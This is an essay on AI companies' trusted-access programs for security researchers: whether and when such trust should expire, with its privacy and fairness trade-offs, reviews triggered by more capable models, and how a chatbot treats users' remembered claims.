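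Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favorably and making honest sales. Forgetting old ratings would not have stopped them if the honest sales were recent. It works better against someone who was honest for years and has recently begun to cheat, because the old record no longer hides the new behavior.

In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone compare the two methods on a person with five good transactions. The estimated chance of the next one going well is about 86 percent without forgetting and 75 percent with a decay factor of 0.5. If the next transaction goes badly, the first estimate falls to 75 percent and the second to just under 50.

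Forgetting makes the system react faster, but it also limits how much trust anyone can earn. With a factor of 0.9, the system never becomes more certain about a person than it would be after eight ordinary observations. ElSalamouny and colleagues add that discounting the past is a mistake if people's behavior doesn't change, and that there is no established way to choose the factor.

These systems would need substantial changes before an AI company could use them. Suppose the company counted each clean month as one good transaction and used a factor of 0.9. After two years, a month's good conduct would have only 8 percent of its original weight. Even a user with a spotless record would always have at least an 8 percent estimated chance of misconduct the next month. The formula also gives users with no record even odds of behaving well, which is far too pessimistic for people who have passed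 a check. And because old ratings fade only when new ones arrive, an account that nobody had used for two years would keep its rating.

A long clean record can also make it easier for a user to misbehave. In the earlier example of dishonest applicants, twelve clean months lowered the chance of bad intentions from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,440. Suppose a user then makes a suspicious request that a dishonest person is ten times as likely to make as an honest one. For a new user, the chance of bad intentions rises to about 1 in 11. For a user with twelve clean months, it rises only to about 1 in 145, which a company might reasonably ignore.

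Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) model the long-run effect of such leniency in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. One player deals with a series of others, who see only unreliable signs of what the player does. The player either always behaves well or merely pretends to because a good reputation is useful. Once the reputation is strong, a single bad sign hardly affects it, so a pretender can cheat a little with almost no harm to that reputation. But they prove that the bad signs add up and the others eventually learn the truth.

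The proof gives no date by which the others will know the player's type, so a trusted user could do a lot of damage first. The result doesn't apply to people whose own interests lead them to behave well, which probably includes most security professionals. It also assumes that the player's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty, such as a chance that the player changes type.

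Under the earlier assumptions about monitoring, about one trusted user in 20,000 has turned to misuse without the company knowing. A long clean record can bring a user's estimated risk down toward that level but not below it, because the hazard rate is above zero and the user might have turned last week. A company can therefore give full credit for years of good conduct, as long as it never lets the estimate fall to zero.

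## Which kinds of trust should lapse, and on what trigger

A time limit that makes sense for one component of trust in a user can be pointless for another, but the interval formula applies a single hazard rate to all of them.

The argument for expiry has four premises:

- Evidence about a user ages.
- A repeat check can tell users who have changed from those who have not.
- The harm this avoids is greater than the burden on everyone else.
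- Nothing less burdensome works as well.

If any one of them is false for a component of trust, that component shouldn't have an expiry date.

| Component | Does the evidence age? | Can a repeat check find the change? | Is it worth the burden? | Is there a lighter alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Very slowly | Yes, but there is rarely a change to find | Rarely | Yes, checking again only if the original check proves faulty |
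| Control of the account | Within hours | Usually | Yes | No |
| Job and authorization | Within months | Often | Yes, if the check is short | Yes for employees, no for people who work alone |
| Intent | Unpredictably | Rarely | No | Yes, if the company keeps and reviews conversations |

### Identity and control of the account

Repeating the researcher's identity check would reveal almost nothing, and it would wrongly reject some genuine users.

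An identity check is more likely to lose its value because someone discovers a flaw in it than because it gets old. If somebody finds a way to fool the selfie test, every approval that relied on it becomes doubtful that day, whatever its age. A one-year term would end those approvals gradually over the following year, so most would still be in force when the danger was greatest. It would be better to recheck everyone affected at once, as OpenAI did in August, but with a proper appeal.

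Control of the account satisfies all four premises, since it can change within hours and proving it with a hardware key takes seconds. Sign-in sessions and access tokens should therefore expire within hours or days. A key does not help if the researcher lends it to a friend along with her laptop. A selfie would show that someone else is using the account, but requiring one every morning would be excessive. The company could ask for one only before an unusually dangerous request, or when the way someone uses the account suddenly changes.

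### Work and permission to test

The researcher's contract usually gives an end date for her permission to test a client's server. A company could ask for that date when she describes the job and let the permission lapse then, instead of guessing how long it should last.

It is harder to set an expiry date for trust based on her occupation, since nobody knows in advance when she will leave security work. A repeat check would depend mostly on her own answer, but it would still identify many people who had moved on, because someone who now sells kitchens has little reason to lie to keep access to exploits. It would miss a person who lied because they wanted the access for something else.

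The company should rely on the employer's records for employees. If the researcher's circumstances change, nobody else is likely to tell the company, so expiry is easier to justify for people who work alone, as long as the check is short.

The company could ask whether she has a current client who can confirm her work, instead of asking her to describe it again. Having no client at the moment should not end her access, since freelancers have quiet months and some hunt for bugs between contracts. But it would give the company a reason to ask what she wants an exploit for.

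### Intent

Critics of expiry can reply, largely correctly, that we learn nothing about a user's intent when trust lapses, because a malicious user can renew with the same passport and the same plausible job.

Renewal could slightly raise the share of malicious users in the trusted group. Suppose that ten of ten thousand trusted users have turned malicious. At renewal, 15 percent of the honest users give up or fail the check, while all ten malicious users pass, so the company prevents no harm. The malicious share rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 850.

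Supporters of expiry can cite David Boone, a spy in the Army who lost his access because of his debts. As in his case, a check can stop a malicious person for a reason unrelated to the malice. But Boone's investigators could look at his finances, and an AI company can't look at a user's.

They could also argue that a renewal form forces a malicious user to lie again in writing, which gives the company clear grounds to close the account later. That is useful once the company suspects the user, but the form doesn't give it a reason to suspect them.

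A reviewer could judge a user's intent more easily by reading a sample of their recent requests at each renewal. But the improvement would come from the reading, which could happen at any time.

### Four policies and two users

The choice of policy affects the researcher differently from someone whose access comes through an employer. Suppose a penetration tester at a bank has trusted access under the bank's approval from May. In August he leaves for a software company that has no approval. The same month, the researcher's client ends her contract.

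| Policy | The independent researcher | The tester who leaves the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry, with revocation for cause | She keeps her access, and nobody learns that the contract has ended | He keeps his access until the bank removes him, because he has done nothing wrong |
| A fixed term of one year | The ended contract can go unnoticed for nine months | The bank's approval also runs until May, so the term has no effect in August |
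| Event triggers | A new device or a stronger model prompts a check, but the lost client does not unless she reports it | He loses access on the day the bank closes his login |
| Gradual narrowing | After some months without new evidence of work, she loses exploit development but keeps malware analysis | His access shrinks, but more slowly than if the bank closed his login |

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the policy of no expiry. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, which gives it no reason to act against a tester who has left. On its Team plans, access covers every user in the organization, so someone who moves from security to marketing keeps it, and an administrator can't remove it from that person alone. On Enterprise plans, administrators assign access by role, which makes a change of job much easier to handle.

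The old clearance rules are a precedent for trust that lasts a fixed term, but computer security has the most demanding version. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide from NIST, advises organizations not to trust a user or device merely because it is inside their network. It also advises them to grant access one session at a time and be ready to check again when time passes, when the user asks for a new resource, or when activity looks abnormal.

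This supports letting proof that the right person controls the account expire very quickly. It offers much less support for repeating a passport check every year, because the software that approves each session relies on identity records the organization already holds. NIST was also thinking of organizations protecting their own systems. An employer knows which server its employee is trying to reach and whether the job requires it, while OpenAI usually has to take the researcher's word for both.

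OpenAI has taken a small step toward granting access per request. With earlier models, a program that didn't specify an access level got the highest level its owner was approved for. Starting with GPT‑6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the request asks for Daybreak. This makes accidental use of Daybreak less likely, but a thief with a working key could still request it.

US banking rules rely mainly on event triggers. A 2016 rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, requires banks to monitor customers for suspicious transactions and to update customer information according to risk. FinCEN explained in 2020 guidance that the rule sets no fixed schedule for updates. A bank must update its information when monitoring reveals a change relevant to the customer's risk.

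The approach suits banks because they see every payment through an account, and the payments usually change when the customer's business does. An AI company can see when a user starts doing a different kind of work, but not when a client has withdrawn permission.

Proposals to match access to danger support narrowing trust gradually. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* bases access on the strength of the model. *Asymmetry by Design*, which proposes favoring cyber defenders, distinguishes capabilities that companies should promote widely, manage, or deny by default. Neither requires trust to decay with time, but both imply that old evidence about a user might still be good enough for malware analysis after it has become too weak for exploit development.

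When an organization applies to Anthropic for a high tier and qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic gives it the lower tier while reviewing the rest. A company could similarly move an existing member down one tier while it checks evidence that has become old.

Narrowing also makes sense in biology, where the worst misuse could be extremely harmful. But research projects often last for years, so evidence of a biologist's work may go out of date more slowly than evidence of a two-week penetration test. A single expiry interval for both fields would be hard to defend.

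For the tester, event triggers are clearly the best of the four policies, provided the bank closes accounts promptly. But they leave him with no access at his new employer, even if his record is long and clean. That seems right for permission to test systems, which belonged to the bank, but it seems wasteful to discard his identity check. The AI company could keep it and ask only about the new job.

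No single policy works as well for the researcher. Narrowing trust is probably the fairest, because she loses little if she forgets to answer a question, and it limits what she can do if her work has ended.

### Privacy

When a user has no employer, revocation and event triggers depend mostly on examining what she types. In *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), the French technology site LeMagIT describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for access to Claude without its filters.

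Keeping a penetration tester's conversations creates a considerable risk for her clients. The conversations can contain network diagrams, passwords and unrepaired flaws, which her contracts may forbid her to share. A thief who stole six months of them from an AI company could use them to attack her clients. Even without a theft, the company's reviewers might read things that a client showed only to her. Asking her about her work twice a year is much less intrusive.

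If the company doesn't keep conversations, automated systems can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can search past conversations for a pattern. Misuse that develops slowly would then take longer to find, perhaps long enough to justify a scheduled check. Expiry may therefore suit users whose data isn't kept.

Requiring renewal would only partly replace monitoring. A renewal could confirm that an organization still has a security team and still needs the access, but it could not show how the team had used the model.

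Anthropic exempts some organizations from its retention requirement but publishes no renewal date for these exemptions, although the argument for one is strongest there. According to its help page, Anthropic also plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This could keep a client's secrets off Anthropic's servers and still preserve evidence of misuse. How much it helps will depend on whether Anthropic can examine the data when the organization itself is under suspicion.

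Individuals don't have this option. A company could let them choose whether it keeps records of their use and schedules no checks, or keeps no records and checks them every few months. The second choice might also exclude the most dangerous capabilities, since a check is a weaker safeguard than a record of use. Some users would still prefer it, and privacy would no longer be available only to large customers.

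### Losing access without being at fault

Trusted access can affect whether clients hire a security professional. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in the field now comes partly from access to models, and that AI companies help decide who gets it. A consultant who loses access for a month is competing with people who still have it.

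People who lose access can usually still use some AI. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the blogger Sebastian van de Meer describes how Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and the older Opus 4.8 took over. He applied to the program the same day. But a weaker or more cautious model is least able to do the work that depends on trusted access.

A company owes more care to an existing member with trusted access than to a new applicant, who has lost nothing if she is refused. The member may have taken on clients because the company approved her, and she can't cancel her contracts with them without harming her reputation and income. Companies can still reasonably argue that nobody is entitled to trusted access, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee it even to customers who sign a contract.

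That care should include notice. A company that revokes access because it suspects misuse may have to act immediately, since a warning would give an attacker time to do damage. But the company knows from the beginning when a fixed term will end, so it has no such reason to withhold notice. It could warn the researcher a month ahead, remind her a week ahead, and tell her exactly what it will ask for.

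Notice also gives a malicious user time to collect exploits, but the company could watch for unusual volumes of dangerous requests before the deadline. It would be unfair to keep the date from everyone because a few people might abuse it. With random checks, however, a company can withhold the day and still announce in advance that checks will happen and what follows from failing one.

The member should also be told what went wrong. OpenAI sends a notice that lets individuals see whether a security setting or their plan caused the loss, but its support staff can't explain a failed verification. Explaining every detail would help attackers pass next time, but naming the component that failed, such as identity, work or account security, would tell an honest person what to fix while revealing very little to attackers.

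Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and recommends doing so when they have stronger evidence. This is better than a permanent rejection, but it isn't an appeal, and software that misread a genuine passport once could do so again. Somebody with the authority to change the result should review the evidence, and a user who has done nothing wrong should keep her existing access until the reviewer decides.

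Expiry is easiest to justify for people who work alone, but they also lose the most if their access lapses by mistake. A bank whose tester loses access can give the job to a colleague, while an independent researcher may have to turn the job down. Companies that make independent users renew more often should also give them the fastest appeals.

### When the model gets stronger

A new model can also raise the risk of trusting someone, even if the person hasn't changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed.

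Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 runs for GPT‑6 Astra and 12 for GPT‑6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT‑6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT‑6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer.

The conditions favored the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders fought back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Because the safeguards were off, the result is more relevant to trusted users, for whom the company has relaxed safeguards but not removed them, than to ordinary users.

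A single test can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a wider range of hacking challenges. GPT‑6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard ones, a large improvement on GPT‑5.6 Sol's 17 percent, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Yearly reviews would have responded too slowly to models' growing ability to attack networks. In April, AISI reported the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had broken into a hardened network. A company that approved a user for one year in April would not have reviewed her again until the following April.

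The evidence about that user may be as good as ever, but she could do far more harm with the new model, so the company needs stronger evidence before trusting her with it. A capability trigger therefore rests on a different argument from expiry, and it could apply to someone the company approved last week.

Repeating the review for every release would be excessive, since OpenAI's list for Daybreak already includes seven general-purpose models from GPT‑6 onward. A better trigger is a model that crosses a danger threshold the company has set in advance. One such threshold is OpenAI's Critical level, which applies to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Astra as its first Critical model, while GPT‑5.6 Sol had reached only the High level.

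Old approvals already carry over to some new models, depending on the company and the tier.

| Existing approval | Newer models it covers | Newer models it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | GPT‑6 Astra, and the GPT‑6.1 and GPT‑6.2 models |
| Daybreak Red | GPT‑6 Astra, and the GPT‑6.1 and GPT‑6.2 models | GPT‑6 Cyber, which needs a separate approval |
| Anthropic's three tiers | New models in general | No exceptions published |

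Coverage here means relaxed safeguards. OpenAI has not relaxed safeguards on its Critical models for Blue, the tier with lighter checks, though Blue members can still use GPT‑6 Astra with the standard ones. When organizations joined Red in August, OpenAI's help page listed only GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 models, but those organizations now appear to get relaxed safeguards on GPT‑6 Astra without another approval. OpenAI is also working on extending GPT‑6 Astra's relaxed safeguards to Blue. If it does so without reviewing members again, someone working alone could get relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's first Critical model based on a check done before that model existed.

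In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic promised each tier access to its most capable models and "new models moving forward". Its help page has since added Claude Mythos 5.2. Each tier also limits what work members may do, so a Defense Access member doesn't gain permission to develop exploits when a stronger model comes out. That helps, but a stronger model may also be more dangerous at permitted tasks, such as confirming that a vulnerability is real.

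When a stronger model triggers a review, the researcher should first be asked whether her work needs that model and whether her account is secure enough for it, rather than for another passport photo. For the most dangerous models, a person should read her answers. She could keep using the older models in the meantime, which avoids much of the unfairness of expiry because she loses no access she already had.

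Approval should also be quick. After the AISI result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, and many of the people who need to do that work would be waiting for approval.

### What a model should do with remembered claims

The researcher's chatbot may remember her as a penetration tester with two regular clients long after one has left. The model should never give restricted help on the basis of that memory, however recent it is, but it can still use the memory to choose a suitable level of detail. If she has become a teacher, the worst likely result is an answer that is too technical, which she can correct.

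The model should store a user's claim with its date, as in "said in May that she was a penetration tester", because "is a penetration tester" becomes false if she changes jobs. If her occupation matters to an ambiguous request in November, the model can ask whether she still does that work, but it should not ask when the answer would make no difference.

A claim about permission should lapse much sooner. If she said in June that a client had approved a test, the model should not assume in November that the approval still stands. It should ask about the current job, and even a convincing answer should justify only the help that her account's trusted status allows.

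A long and friendly history also shouldn't gradually make the model less careful, since its trust in a user may be based only on what that user has told it, as may have happened with Jane Doe's former boyfriend.

Old memories can count against people too. Van de Meer points out, citing Anthropic's help page, that the safety classifiers examine everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A note that the researcher once analyzed ransomware could therefore contribute to a false alarm. She should be able to see and delete such a note, and the model could drop it when the project ends.

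The company should keep its own record of serious warning signs rather than rely on a memory that the user can edit. If a user described a plan to break into a former client's network, for example, a person should decide whether she keeps her trusted status. An angry remark she made about that client in March, however, would not justify refusing her requests in November.
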